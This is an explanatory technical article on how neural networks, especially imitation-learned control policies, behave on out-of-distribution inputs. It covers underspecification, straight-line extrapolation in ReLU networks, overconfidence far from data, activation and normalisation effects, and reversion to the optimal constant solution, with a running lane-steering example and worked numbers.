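# Undefined out-of-distribution predictions of neural networks and what they do to policies in unfamiliar states

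## Policies, demonstrations and states outside the training data

A neural network is a function with many adjustable weights. Training sets the weights by reducing a loss, which measures the network's error on a collection of examples. The trained network produces an output for any input of the right size, even one unlike any of the examples. Such an input is out-of-distribution (OOD), meaning that the distribution behind the training data gives it little or no probability. Palenicek, Vogt and colleagues (2026) call a network's predictions on OOD inputs "undefined" in their paper on *XQCfD*, a method for training robots from demonstrations. Undefined predictions matter most when a network controls something, because its outputs are actions.

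### A steering example

Suppose a car drives along a straight lane. Its state s is its distance from the lane centre in metres, positive to the right. Its action a is a steering command between −1 (full left) and 1 (full right). A policy is a function from the state to an action, or to a probability distribution over actions. Real machines can seldom measure the state directly, so their policies take an observation such as a camera image instead. A language model is also a policy, with the text so far as the state and the next piece of text as the action.

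A demonstration is a recorded sequence of states and actions from an expert. The expert is often a person at the controls, but Santana (2025) points out in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* that it can also be a scripted controller or an already trained policy. In the example, a careful driver steers back towards the centre in proportion to the offset, so that a = −s, and never strays more than half a metre from the centre. Every recorded state therefore lies between −0.5 and 0.5.

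Behavioural cloning trains a policy to reproduce those actions by ordinary supervised learning. Santana writes the loss as an average over the M recorded state-action pairs:

L(θ) = (1/M) Σᵢ ℓ(aᵢ, f(sᵢ, θ))

Here θ stands for the network's weights, f(sᵢ, θ) is its output in state sᵢ, and ℓ is the penalty for missing the expert's action aᵢ, commonly the squared difference. If the recorded pairs are (−0.4, 0.4), (0, 0) and (0.5, −0.5), and the network outputs 0.3, 0 and −0.5, the loss is (0.01 + 0 + 0)/3, or about 0.003. No term in the sum involves s = 3, where the car has left its lane, so the loss is the same whether the network's output there is full left or full right.

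Training changes the output at s = 3 only as a side effect. The same weights produce the output in every state, so a step that corrects the error at −0.4 also changes the output at 3, and there is no training example at 3 to correct that change. More data from the same expert would not help, because the average over the examples estimates an expectation over the states the expert visits, and a state the expert never visits has zero weight in that expectation too. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that learns to cross a city by copying an expert's turns and can fail at intersections the expert never drove through.

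### Policies that output a distribution

*D2 Actor Critic* (2025) describes a squashed Gaussian policy as the usual choice for continuous actions such as steering. The network has two outputs, or heads, which give a mean μ(s) and the logarithm of a standard deviation σ(s). The policy draws a number u from the normal distribution with that mean and standard deviation, then takes the action a = tanh(u). Tanh is an S-shaped curve that maps every number to a value between −1 and 1, so the action always stays within the limits. If μ = −0.55 and σ = 0.1 at s = 0.5, the typical action is tanh(−0.55), or about −0.50, which matches the driver's action. Roughly two thirds of draws give actions between −0.57 and −0.42.

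*Soft Actor-Critic* (2018), which presents a reinforcement learning algorithm built on this kind of policy, gives the log-probability density of an action:

log π(a | s) = log N(u; μ, σ²) − log(1 − tanh²(u))

The second term corrects for how tanh compresses the number line. Cloning can then train the policy to raise this log-likelihood for the recorded actions. Palenicek and colleagues instead train the mean head by squared error and the variance head by likelihood. Both methods sum the loss over recorded states only, so σ(3) is as unconstrained as μ(3). Far from the data, the predictive variance is therefore not a reliable measure of the policy's uncertainty, and a small σ is no evidence that the action is good.

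Entropy is the average negative log-probability, and it measures how spread out a distribution is. In Santana's example, three outcomes with probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 have entropy 0.64, while 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 give 1.03. Entropy can be negative for continuous quantities, and the steering policy at s = 0.5 has an entropy of about −1.2. On the interval from −1 to 1, the uniform distribution has the maximum entropy, ln 2 (about 0.69), because it makes every steering command equally likely.

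A squashed Gaussian is close to uniform when μ = 0 and σ is around 0.9. A much larger σ makes it less uniform, because tanh then sends most draws close to the ends of the range. Implementations commonly clip log σ, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives −20 to 2 as an example of the permitted range. At the upper limit, σ is about 7.4 and nearly nine in ten draws land beyond ±0.76. A car under that policy would jerk from side to side rather than drive cautiously.

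The KL divergence measures how far one distribution P is from another, Q. For two normal distributions it is

ln(σ_Q/σ_P) + (σ_P² + (μ_P − μ_Q)²)/(2σ_Q²) − ½

The KL divergence between two normal distributions with means of −0.55 and −0.35 is 2.0 if both standard deviations are 0.1, but only 0.08 if both are 0.5. The same shift in the mean therefore produces a larger divergence when the distributions are narrow. Applying the same tanh to both distributions leaves the divergence unchanged. Reinforcement learning, which improves a policy by trial and reward, often uses this divergence as a penalty for moving away from a reference policy. Palenicek and colleagues note that if the reference is uniform, the penalty amounts to a reward for entropy.

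### How a state can be unfamiliar

Covariate shift is a change in which inputs occur while the correct answer for each input stays the same. Steering left is correct at 0.9 metres to the right even if the driver never went there; only how often the car is there changes. A cloned policy can cause this shift by itself, because each action affects the next observation. Small errors put the car in states the driver avoided, and this drift can lead to further drift. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) organises its survey of robotics around this loop between actions and observations. The shift can also come from the recorded data. *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Behavioral Cloning via Robust Stationary Distribution Correction* (Seo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studies shift caused by biased data collection and incomplete trajectories.

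Image classifiers can face a harsher problem than steering policies. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, contrast covariate shift with semantic shift, in which the input belongs to a class the network has no label for. If a classifier of cats and dogs is shown an aeroplane, for example, every answer it can give is wrong. A steering policy always has some action available, though there may be states in which no action is good.

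Distance from the data also affects how reliable a network's output is. Suppose the recordings include s = 0.1 and s = 0.2 but nothing between them. A network that fits both points could be far wrong at s = 0.15 only if its output changed sharply between them. At s = 0.6, the car is just past the last recorded state, and a smooth continuation of the driver's rule still gives a sensible command. At s = 3, no nearby data constrain the output, and common networks tend to extrapolate in a straight line.

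An input can also be new only in how it combines familiar values. Suppose the steering state also includes speed, and the driver wandered up to 0.5 metres from the centre at 30 km/h but never more than 0.1 metres at 90 km/h. An offset of 0.4 metres at 90 km/h would then be a new combination, and the steering command that suits this offset at 30 km/h could be dangerous. *Compositional Generalization from First Principles* (2023) uses the term compositional support when every component of the test input occurs in training, even if the combination does not. The problem is interpolation if the training data lacks values in the middle of a component's range, and extrapolation if it lacks values at either end.

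*Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) grades text tasks on a scale from operations identical to those in training, through new compositions of them and partly unseen compositions, to entirely unseen operations. For robotics, *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* (2025) separates visual changes that leave the required behaviour the same, such as a different background, from changes that alter it, such as a new gripper. This distinction helps because a policy that ignores the change will still act correctly against a new background but may fail badly with a new gripper.

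### Why "in distribution" is hard to pin down for images and text

When a state is a single number, you can easily check whether it lies within the range of the training data. For example, 3 lies outside a range of −0.5 to 0.5. For states with many numbers, the natural equivalent of this range is the convex hull, the smallest region without dents or holes that contains all the training points. The convex hull is a poor test for images, which have thousands of dimensions even at thumbnail size. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (2021) argues that above about 100 dimensions, a new sample almost never falls inside the hull unless the number of training samples grows exponentially with the dimension. By this test, nearly every image is an extrapolation, including those that networks classify well.

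Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, replied by looking at the last hidden layer, the network's final internal representation of its input. Most test samples lie inside the hull of the training data there, and measures of closeness to the training data tracked accuracy better than hull membership did. Ordinary test images can therefore still be called "familiar" in the everyday sense, but closeness inside the network can mislead when the input is truly new. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. The representations of dogs largely overlapped with those of cats, since nothing in the task required features that distinguish the two. A detector based on distance in that representation scored 0.537, where guessing scores 0.5.

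Another way to detect unfamiliar inputs is to learn the probability distribution of the training images and flag inputs that have low probability. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues tested this in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018) with several kinds of generative model trained on photographs of objects such as dogs, trucks and horses. The models assigned higher likelihood to pictures of house numbers than to the object photographs.

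Whether a state counts as familiar can also depend on whether one describes it by its physical factors or by its pixels. *AnyGoal* (2026), which studies networks that predict how an environment will respond to actions, distinguishes the support of physical factors from the support of observations. Each factor in a scene can take a value that occurs in training while the resulting image is still new to the part of the network that processes images.

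Large language models train on more text than anyone can survey, which makes it hard to tell which inputs are new to them. To avoid this problem, Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, trained a small model from scratch on simple generated stories that they expected to contain no typos, so that any typo would be new to it. They then decomposed the model's internal activity into separate features and counted them. With a typo in every word, one middle layer used nearly 30% more features than on clean text. They also put typos into the questions of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. With only 5% of the words affected, the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B, a publicly available language model, fell from 66.7% to 51.0%. But web text is full of misspellings, so it would be odd to say that typos as such lie outside a large model's training distribution. For models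 of this size, "out-of-distribution" is better treated as a matter of degree, and the respect in which an input is unusual should be stated.

### What "undefined" means

At s = 3, the steering network computes a definite μ and σ, and the same weights give the same two numbers every time, even though the action drawn from them varies. The output is undefined in the sense that the training objective did not determine it. Two networks can match the driver in every recorded state while one steers hard left at s = 3 and the other hard right, and the training loss does not favour either. *A Theoretical Analysis of Provable Compositional Generalization in Neural Networks* (2025) makes the same point about new combinations: the solutions that fit the training data may include some that generalise and some that do not, and training loss alone cannot distinguish them. Something else, such as the network's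 architecture, has to favour one solution over another, and this preference is usually called inductive bias.

An undefined output can be correct. The network that steers hard left at s = 3 does what the driver would have done, although no training example showed it that. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) reports that recent cloned policies can often cope with OOD situations that are brief and not too severe, especially after training on very large datasets, and that the danger comes from several unfamiliar observations in a row. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) also notes that observations can differ from the training data without causing the policy to fail, which is one reason its failure-detection method monitors the policy's actions and its progress on the task.

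## Why training leaves distant outputs unconstrained

A very small network is enough to show how two policies that match the driver can steer in opposite directions at s = 3. It uses the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, a common building block of neural networks. A ReLU computes relu(z) = max(0, z), so it passes positive numbers through and replaces negative ones with zero. The policy combines three of them:

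f(s) = −relu(s) + relu(−s) + c · relu(s − 0.6)

The first two terms add up to −s, which is the driver's rule. The third term is zero in every recorded state because the driver never went more than 0.5 metres from the centre, so the training loss is zero for every value of c. At s = 3 the output is −3 + 2.4c. If c = 0, this is −3, which the steering limit cuts to −1, or full left, but if c = 2, it is 1.8, and the car steers full right, further out of its lane.

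Gradient descent, the standard way to train a network, repeatedly adjusts each weight to lower the loss. Changing c does not change the loss, so c keeps its initial value. Many training runs also use weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each step. This would pull c towards zero, and the car would then steer full left. The steering direction at s = 3 thus depends on the initial weights and the training method, and the driver's data have no influence on c.

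### Many functions fit the same data

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can return many different models that do equally well on new examples from the training distribution. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) points out that minimising the training loss leaves out-of-distribution performance underspecified by definition.

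Even simple models have this problem. The 2020 paper begins with a standard epidemic model that has two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the average number of days D that a person stays infectious. Early in an epidemic, almost everyone is still susceptible and infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, so early data determine only this difference. For example, β = 1.3 with D = 1 and β = 0.35 with D = 20 both give a growth rate of 0.3 per day, but the first epidemic peaks with about 3% of the population infected at once and the second with about 58%. In the paper's simulations, the forecast depended on the initial value of D used in the fitting procedure.

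Linear models have the same weakness when their inputs are correlated. The paper compares 1,000 linear models that predict eye pressure from genetic variants, each using a different selection from groups of closely correlated variants. The models performed similarly on British test subjects, but their performance varied far more on people from other backgrounds. The rank correlation between performance on the two groups was only 0.135, so choosing the model that did best on British subjects would have helped little with the others.

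In *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026) trained a network on sin x for x between −π and π, one full period. The network had five hidden layers of 256 units, with tanh activations instead of ReLU. Its average error in that range was 0.3% of the average size of the target. Between π and 3π the error was 155.9%, worse than the 100% error from predicting zero everywhere. When the same architecture received sin x and cos x as inputs instead of x, its error was 0.3% in both ranges. These inputs repeat every period, so values of x beyond π produce the same pairs as values in the training range. For example, x = 2π gives the same pair as x = 0.

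Choosing those inputs assumes that the function repeats, and one period of data gives little evidence for that. The degree-nine Taylor polynomial of the sine stays within about 0.01 of the sine inside the window, but at x = 3π the polynomial is about 800 and the sine is zero.

Aguilar and colleagues also prove a limit on what any test inside the window can achieve. Take two candidate functions with a root-mean-square gap of ε inside the window, and n measurements with random noise of standard deviation σ. For at least one of the two candidates, the chance that the test identifies it correctly is at most

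Φ(√n · ε / 2σ)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With n = 100, ε = 0.01 and σ = 0.5, the limit is 54%, barely better than tossing a coin. With 10,000 measurements it rises to 84%. The limit also applies to cross-validation, which scores a model on held-out parts of the training data.

This result applies only when noise hides the difference between the candidates. The sine experiments had too little noise for that, so the data could in principle distinguish the sine from the polynomial. Cross-validation still chose polynomial inputs over the sine and cosine in 56 of 300 trials. Scoring the candidates on points just outside the training window chose correctly every time, but this requires some data from that region.

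The wrong candidate can even fit familiar data better than the right one. In a test on periodic functions of several variables, inputs with a frequency 10% too low gave an error of 0.004 on familiar data, against 0.008 for the correct inputs. Outside the training range, the error with the wrong frequency was about 30 times larger.

### What decides the output instead

A formula that Domingos published in 2020 shows how large the side effects of training on distant outputs are. For squared error and very small training steps, the output at any input x after training is

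f(x) = f₀(x) − (2/N) Σₙ ∫ (fₜ(xₙ) − yₙ) Kₜ(x, xₙ) dt

Here f₀ is the network before training, fₜ is the network at time t, and the sum runs over the N training examples. Each example contributes its error at that time, multiplied by a weight Kₜ(x, xₙ). This weight measures how much correcting the output at xₙ also moves the output at x. It is the inner product of two gradients of the network's output with respect to its parameters, one taken at x and the other at xₙ.

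For a straight-line model f(s) = ws + b, the gradient is (s, 1), so K(s, s′) = ss′ + 1. A step that corrects an error at s = 0.4 moves the output there by 0.4 × 0.4 + 1 = 1.16 units. The same step moves the output at s = 3 by 0.4 × 3 + 1 = 2.2 units, almost twice as much. A distant output can therefore change more than the output that the step corrects.

The formula includes every choice that determines a distant output. The initial weights set f₀, and the architecture determines the gradients. In *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization*, Guo, He and Morel (2026) extended the formula to commonly used optimisers, for networks with smooth activation functions, and found that each optimiser weights the training errors differently. For example, momentum carries earlier gradients forward with a gradual decay, while Adam rescales some directions relative to others.

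Researchers can see the effect of the initial weights by repeating a training run with a different random seed, the number that sets the starting weights and other random choices. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* describes experiments that changed the seed, or something similarly minor, for networks that process images, text and medical records. The retrained networks scored almost the same on ordinary test data but behaved differently on tests of specific shifts in the data. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) argues that stronger evidence is needed to claim that one medical imaging model beats another if two copies of the same model can differ this much.

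Aguilar and colleagues trained a network to find tumours in tissue images from three hospitals. They scored it by the probability that it ranks a random tumour image above a random normal one. On new images from the same hospitals, the score was about 0.998. At a hospital with a different staining protocol, it averaged 0.754 over five seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.059. Converting all images to a common stain colour raised the average to 0.984 and cut the standard deviation to 0.001.

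However, agreement between seeds does not show that an output is correct. The sine network's error averaged 155.9% over three seeds, with a standard deviation of only 4 percentage points. All three runs had the same architecture and extrapolated in much the same wrong way.

### Why a ReLU network ends in straight lines

For ReLU networks, the architecture's influence on distant outputs is simple enough to derive. Take a network with one hidden layer. It computes W₁x + b₁, applies the ReLUs, then multiplies by W₂ and adds b₂. For a given input, some ReLUs are on, because their input is positive, and the rest are off. Let Σ be a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each unit that is on and a 0 for each unit that is off. The output is then

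f(x) = W₂Σ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂ = (W₂ΣW₁)x + (W₂Σb₁ + b₂)

While the same units stay on, Σ is constant, and the output has the form Vx + a, where the matrix V and the vector a are fixed. Such a function is affine, meaning that its output changes at a constant rate along any line of inputs. Deeper networks have more factors in the product, but their output has the same form. Convolutional layers and average pooling, both common in image networks, are linear operations, so they preserve this form.

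Inputs that share the same on/off pattern form a convex polytope, a region with flat sides and no dents. A network with N units has at most 2^N patterns, so the number of regions is finite. ReLU networks are called piecewise affine because they are affine within each region.

Multiplying an input x by a growing number t traces a ray from the origin. Each region is convex, so it contains the whole segment between any two of its points, and a ray that leaves it cannot return. Since there are finitely many regions, the ray must cross a last boundary and then stay in one region. Beyond that boundary the output is t(Vx) + a, a straight line in t. In the three-unit policy, the last bend to the right of the centre is at s = 0.6, and the output has a slope of c − 1 after it.

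More training data helps a network place its bends only within the range the data cover. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) fitted networks of 12 ReLUs to x² between −3 and 3. Going from 5 to 150 training points cut the error from 0.40 to 0.05, while the number of bends in use rose only from 10 to 12. The extra points mostly improved the positions of existing bends. Since there were no training points beyond 3, the data could not determine where the network should bend there.

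In a squashed Gaussian policy built on a ReLU network, the outputs for the mean μ(s) and log σ also eventually follow straight lines as the car moves further away. Unless the line for the mean is flat, tanh(μ(s)) approaches −1 or 1, which means full steering in one direction or the other. The standard deviation grows or shrinks exponentially until it reaches the clipping limit, unless the line for log σ is flat.

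### Confidence far from the data

A classifier computes one raw score, or logit, for each class. The softmax function turns the logits f₁, …, f_K into probabilities by exponentiating each logit and dividing by the sum of the exponentials, so class k gets the probability exp(f_k)/Σᵣ exp(fᵣ). The classifier's confidence is the largest of these probabilities.

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) uses the ray argument to prove that confidence approaches certainty far from the data. Theorem 3.1 assumes that in every region, no two rows of the matrix V are identical. Then for almost every input x and any ε > 0, there are a factor α and a class k such that the network gives class k a probability of at least 1 − ε at αx. This probability tends to 1 as α grows without limit.

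In the last region on the ray, each logit follows a straight line whose slope depends on its class's row of V. If one slope is larger than all the others, the gap between that class's logit and the rest grows without limit, so its softmax probability approaches 1. The proof does not cover identical rows, which would give two logits the same slope, but Hein and colleagues consider this hardly imaginable in a normally trained network. "Almost every" excludes the rare directions in which two different rows tie for the largest slope.

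Suppose the logits of two classes differ by 0.8t + 0.5 at distance t along the ray. The confidence is then 1/(1 + e^−(0.8t + 0.5)), which is 0.79 at t = 1, 0.989 at t = 5 and 0.9998 at t = 10. The evidence for the class is no better at t = 10 than at t = 1, since there are no training data at either distance.

A common way to reduce overconfidence is to divide all logits by a number T, called the temperature, before applying softmax. With T = 5, the confidence at t = 10 falls from 0.9998 to 0.85. But a fixed T only divides the slope, so the gap between logits still grows without limit, and the confidence returns to 0.9998 at t = 52.5. Rescaling also lowers confidence near the data, from 0.79 to 0.56 at t = 1. Letting the classifier decline to answer when its confidence is low does not help either, because its confidence on these inputs is high.

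Hein and colleagues tested the effect by multiplying images of random noise by larger and larger factors until a classifier reached 99.9% confidence. They always found a large enough factor, with a median of 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Training the networks for low confidence on noise usually raised the factor needed but did not remove the effect.

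Other kinds of network can avoid the problem. A radial basis function (RBF) network computes each logit from the distances between the input and the training points x₁, …, x_N:

f_k(x) = Σₗ α_kl · exp(−γ‖x − xₗ‖²)

Every term shrinks towards zero as the input moves away from the data. All the logits therefore approach zero, and softmax gives each of the K classes a probability near 1/K. Theorem 3.2 by Hein and colleagues states how far away is far enough. Let r be the distance from x to the nearest training point, and let A be the largest value, over all pairs of classes, of the summed absolute differences between their coefficients α. Every class probability is within ε of 1/K if

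r² ≥ (1/γ) · ln(A / ln(1 + Kε))

With two classes, γ = 1, A = 10 and ε = 0.01, the right-hand side is 6.2. Both probabilities lie between 0.49 and 0.51 at any input more than 2.5 units from every training point. An RBF network may still misclassify such an input, but not with high confidence.

### How soon the straight line starts, and when it is right

The region argument shows that the output eventually becomes straight, but not how far from the data this happens. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) shows how far for ReLU networks with two layers of weights trained on squared error. The analysis uses the neural tangent kernel (NTK) regime, an idealisation in which the network is infinitely wide, starts from random weights with a particular scaling, and learns by infinitely small steps. In this regime, the weights K in Domingos's formula stay fixed during training,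 so we can calculate the trained function.

Their Theorem 1 describes the network's output at distance t from the origin in direction v. As t grows, the slope of the output along v approaches a constant β_v that depends on the training data and the direction. The difference between the slope and β_v shrinks in proportion to 1/t, because the share of hidden units that can still switch on or off farther along the ray also falls as 1/t.

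Experiments suggest that real networks become nearly linear sooner than this. Xu and colleagues trained finite networks in more than 2,000 combinations of tasks and settings, including four-layer networks outside the theorem's scope. They measured each network's output along 5,000 random directions, starting at the edge of the training data. A straight line explained more than 99% of the variation in the output in over 96% of cases. As a result, the networks generally failed to extrapolate quadratic, cosine and square-root functions, even when they fitted them well inside the training range.

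A straight continuation is correct if the target is also straight. Theorem 2 by Xu and colleagues shows, under the same NTK assumptions, that the network converges to a linear target everywhere as the number of examples grows, provided the training distribution covers a connected set of points that includes some point in every direction from the origin. Every direction must be covered because each has its own final slope. When the researchers held one input constant in the training data or allowed only positive values for some inputs, extrapolation error rose sharply.

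The steering example meets this condition because the driver's rule a = −s is linear and the recordings cover both sides of the centre. A sufficiently wide network trained in the NTK regime would therefore steer full left at s = 3, as the driver would. The three-unit policy with c = 2 fits the recordings equally well, but training in this regime does not lead to it. If the driver had drifted only to the right, the theorem would guarantee nothing on either side.

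Architecture can also reduce a nonlinear problem to one where the network only has to learn a linear function. Xu and colleagues consider networks that find the shortest path through a graph, a set of points joined by links of different lengths. The standard method repeatedly adds a link's length to the distance found so far and keeps the smallest result. If taking the minimum is built into the network, its trained parts only need to learn addition, which is linear. Such networks extrapolated well to larger graphs and longer links, while networks that summed the results had to learn the minimum from data and extrapolated worse.

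### Other activation functions

A network's activation function, which it applies in each unit, strongly affects its output beyond the data. Some networks use tanh or the similar sigmoid function instead of ReLU. Both functions level off for large inputs, so the network's output does too. When Rocha and colleagues fitted a sigmoid network to x² between −3 and 3, its output flattened out at about 20 on one side and 23 on the other. It rose well past 9, the target's value at the edges of the data, but did not keep growing as x² does.

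A tanh classifier cannot reach complete certainty because its logits have an upper limit, but that limit may be high. If each of 100 hidden units can contribute up to 0.1 to the gap between two logits, the gap can reach 10, which corresponds to a confidence of 0.99995.

GELU is a smooth relative of ReLU that is standard in transformers, the architecture behind most language models. It multiplies its input z by Φ(z), so it behaves like z for large positive inputs and approaches zero for large negative ones. One might expect a GELU network to grow on one side of the data and flatten on the other. Rocha and colleagues found that it grows on both. Fitting a symmetric curve such as x² usually takes some units with positive input weights and others with negative ones, and each group dominates on its own side. The simplest case is a pair of mirror-image units:

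xΦ(x) + (−x)Φ(−x) = x(Φ(x) − Φ(−x))

For large positive or negative x this is close to |x|, which grows in both directions.

The trained network had 64 hidden units, 34 with positive input weights and 30 with negative ones. Far from the data, its slope approached 5.50 on the right and −5.93 on the left. At x = 200 it returned about 1,100, but the correct value is 40,000. Of 15 networks of different widths, 14 diverged on both sides, and the exception had only positive input weights. Closer to the data, the GELU network followed the parabola better than the ReLU and sigmoid networks, so its straight-line growth matters mainly at greater distances.

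A periodic activation function such as the cosine keeps oscillating within fixed bounds as its input grows, which is useful only if the target repeats with the same period. Xu and colleagues found that networks extrapolate well when the activation resembles the target, for instance when a tanh network learns a tanh function from a wide enough range of data. However, cosine networks were hard to train on high-dimensional inputs. Networks with the activation z² extrapolated a quadratic target correctly with two layers but not with four, because extra layers produce higher powers.

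### Where the theorems stop applying

Theorem 3.1 by Hein and colleagues requires inputs that can grow without limit. Pixel values have a fixed range, usually 0 to 1, so an image cannot move arbitrarily far along a ray. Classifiers can still be overconfident within that range. When the researchers scaled up the pixel values of noise images and then clipped them to the valid range, ordinary networks still had more than 95% confidence on at least 98.7% of the images.

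Many modern networks contain normalisation layers. Layer normalisation takes the values in one layer, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation, so multiplying all the values by ten leaves the result unchanged. This stops the growth along a ray. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) proved in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* that, in infinitely wide networks trained to convergence, one such layer keeps the output, averaged over random initial weights, within a fixed bound for every possible input. Without the layer, some training sets make the average output grow without limit.

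The bound depends on the training process as well as the architecture. Ziomek and colleagues show that, even with layer normalisation, some weight settings that minimise the training loss produce arbitrarily large outputs. Their guarantee holds because gradient descent from random initial weights does not end up at those settings.

Bounded outputs are sometimes more accurate. Ziomek and colleagues trained networks to predict a structural measurement of proteins, using only proteins with a surface area below 20,000 square ångströms. On larger proteins, networks with layer normalisation explained 50% of the variation and those without it explained 31%. On familiar proteins, the difference was only one or two percentage points. For the steering policy, however, an output that levels off too early would be worse than one that continues the driver's straight line.

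Real unfamiliar inputs are rarely rescaled versions of familiar ones. A theorem about distant points on a ray therefore does not predict a network's confidence on a photograph of an unknown animal. On real images, the measured overconfidence is milder. The CIFAR-10 network tested by Hein and colleagues had an average confidence of 0.95 on its own test images and 0.80 on pictures of house numbers, which belong to none of its ten classes. A confidence threshold that accepted 95% of the test images also accepted 78% of the house numbers. With high-dimensional inputs, networks often move towards a constant, average prediction, rather than towards certainty, as the inputs become less familiar.

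## When networks fall back on an average prediction

In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found that when networks take high-dimensional inputs, such as images and text, their predictions often drift towards a constant value as the inputs become less familiar. This finding challenges the view that outputs far from the training data are arbitrary. The constant is usually close to the optimal constant solution (OCS), the single output that would minimise the average training loss if the network could not use its input. They call this pattern "reversion to the OCS" and present it as a tendency with known exceptions. Where it holds, you can roughly predict a network's output on a very unfamiliar input from the training labels and the loss function alone.

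### Calculating the optimal constant solution

For training labels y₁, …, y_N and a loss ℓ, the OCS is the constant c that minimises

(1/N) Σᵢ ℓ(c, yᵢ)

The three recorded actions in the steering example are 0.4, 0 and −0.5. With squared error, the constant c that gives the lowest average loss is their mean, about −0.03. A camera-based policy that reverted to this value would steer almost straight ahead, whatever the camera showed.

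A network trained with a Gaussian likelihood outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. Leaving out constants, its loss is log σ² + (y − μ)²/σ². The best constant μ is again the average label, and the best constant σ² is the average squared deviation from it. For the three actions, σ² = 0.136 and σ is about 0.37. On a familiar image, a well-trained network would output a much smaller σ, because the driver's action in a given state hardly varies. Its predicted variance would therefore grow if it reverted to these constants on unfamiliar images.

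The same formulas apply to a squashed Gaussian policy if you use the values before the tanh, because the correction term for the tanh does not depend on μ or σ. They give μ ≈ −0.04 and σ ≈ 0.40, and about two thirds of the resulting actions lie between −0.41 and 0.34. This distribution is much narrower than a uniform one over steering commands. A policy that reverts to its OCS therefore reproduces the driver's overall mix of actions rather than giving an uninformative output.

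With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, the optimal constant solution (OCS) is the distribution of labels in the training data. Suppose six of ten training images are labeled "straight", three "left" and one "right". If a network predicts the same distribution q for every image, its average loss is the entropy of the label proportions plus the KL divergence of those proportions from q. This loss is lowest when q equals the proportions, which makes the divergence zero, so the OCS is 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Its average loss is 0.90, compared with 1.10 for three equal probabilities. If all classes are equally common, the OCS is uniform.

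### What the experiments measured

Kang and colleagues trained networks on eight datasets, seven of images and one of text, and tested them on shifted data. For example, they tested object classifiers on sketches and artistic renditions of the same kinds of object, and a network for skin images on patients from other countries. The image networks were convolutional. For text, they used DistilBERT, a small transformer, to rate Amazon reviews by users not in the training data.

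The experiments covered three losses. Classifiers used cross-entropy, and networks that predicted a continuous quantity, such as a person's age, used Gaussian likelihood. Networks that predicted the reward for each possible answer to a classification question, including abstaining, used squared error.

To measure how unfamiliar a test set was, the researchers trained a simple classifier to distinguish its examples from the training examples. For images, the classifier was linear and used features from a separate, pretrained network. The OOD score is the average probability the classifier gives that a test example came from the test set. It is 0.5 if the classifier can't tell the two sets apart and 1 if it separates them perfectly.

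The researchers measured the distance to the optimal constant solution (OCS) by KL divergence for models trained with cross-entropy or Gaussian likelihood, and by squared distance for the reward predictors. In the example with three commands, the divergence from the OCS is 0.42 for a prediction of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, and 0.03 for a less certain prediction of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1.

Across the datasets and losses, predictions moved closer to the OCS as the OOD score rose. Shrinking logits could explain this for classifiers with balanced classes, because softmax gives a uniform distribution, which is also the OCS, when all the logits approach zero. But shrinking outputs can't explain the results for the Gaussian networks, whose predicted variance increased with the shift, as expected if predictions revert to the OCS.

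The evidence is thinner for transformers than for convolutional networks, because it comes from one dataset. To make the shift in that dataset larger, the researchers kept only misclassified reviews. Classifiers tend to be less confident when they are wrong, so this selection could bring the average prediction closer to the OCS even without a shift.

Kang and colleagues also note two limits of their measures. A test set made up of one unusual kind of training image would get a high OOD score, even though the network had learned from such images. The distance to the OCS is averaged over each test set, so it can be compared between test sets only if their label proportions are similar.

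Predictions can also move towards the OCS without reaching it. Hein and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 network on house numbers and found it less confident than on familiar images. Its predictions were still far from the OCS, which gives each of ten balanced classes a probability of only 0.10.

### Why the input loses its influence

A layer multiplies its input features φ by a weight matrix and adds a bias vector b, which is the same for every input. Trained weight matrices are often close to low rank, so they respond strongly to only a few directions in feature space. Suppose a layer has two input features and computes 2φ₁ + b, ignoring φ₂. A familiar input with features (3, 0.5) contributes 6 to the result. An unfamiliar input with features (0.5, 3) contributes only 1, although its feature vector has the same length. If this happens in several successive layers, little of the input's contribution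 is left, and the biases largely determine the output.

Kang and colleagues measured these steps in networks trained on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10. As they rotated the digits or added noise to the photographs, a smaller share of the feature vector lay in the directions to which W responds most strongly. Wφ also shrank in the later layers, by more in each successive layer. They then set Wφ to zero in one of the last layers and computed the output from the biases alone. This output was close to the OCS for both cross-entropy and squared error. A larger network trained on ImageNet photographs showed the same trends on sketches and renditions.

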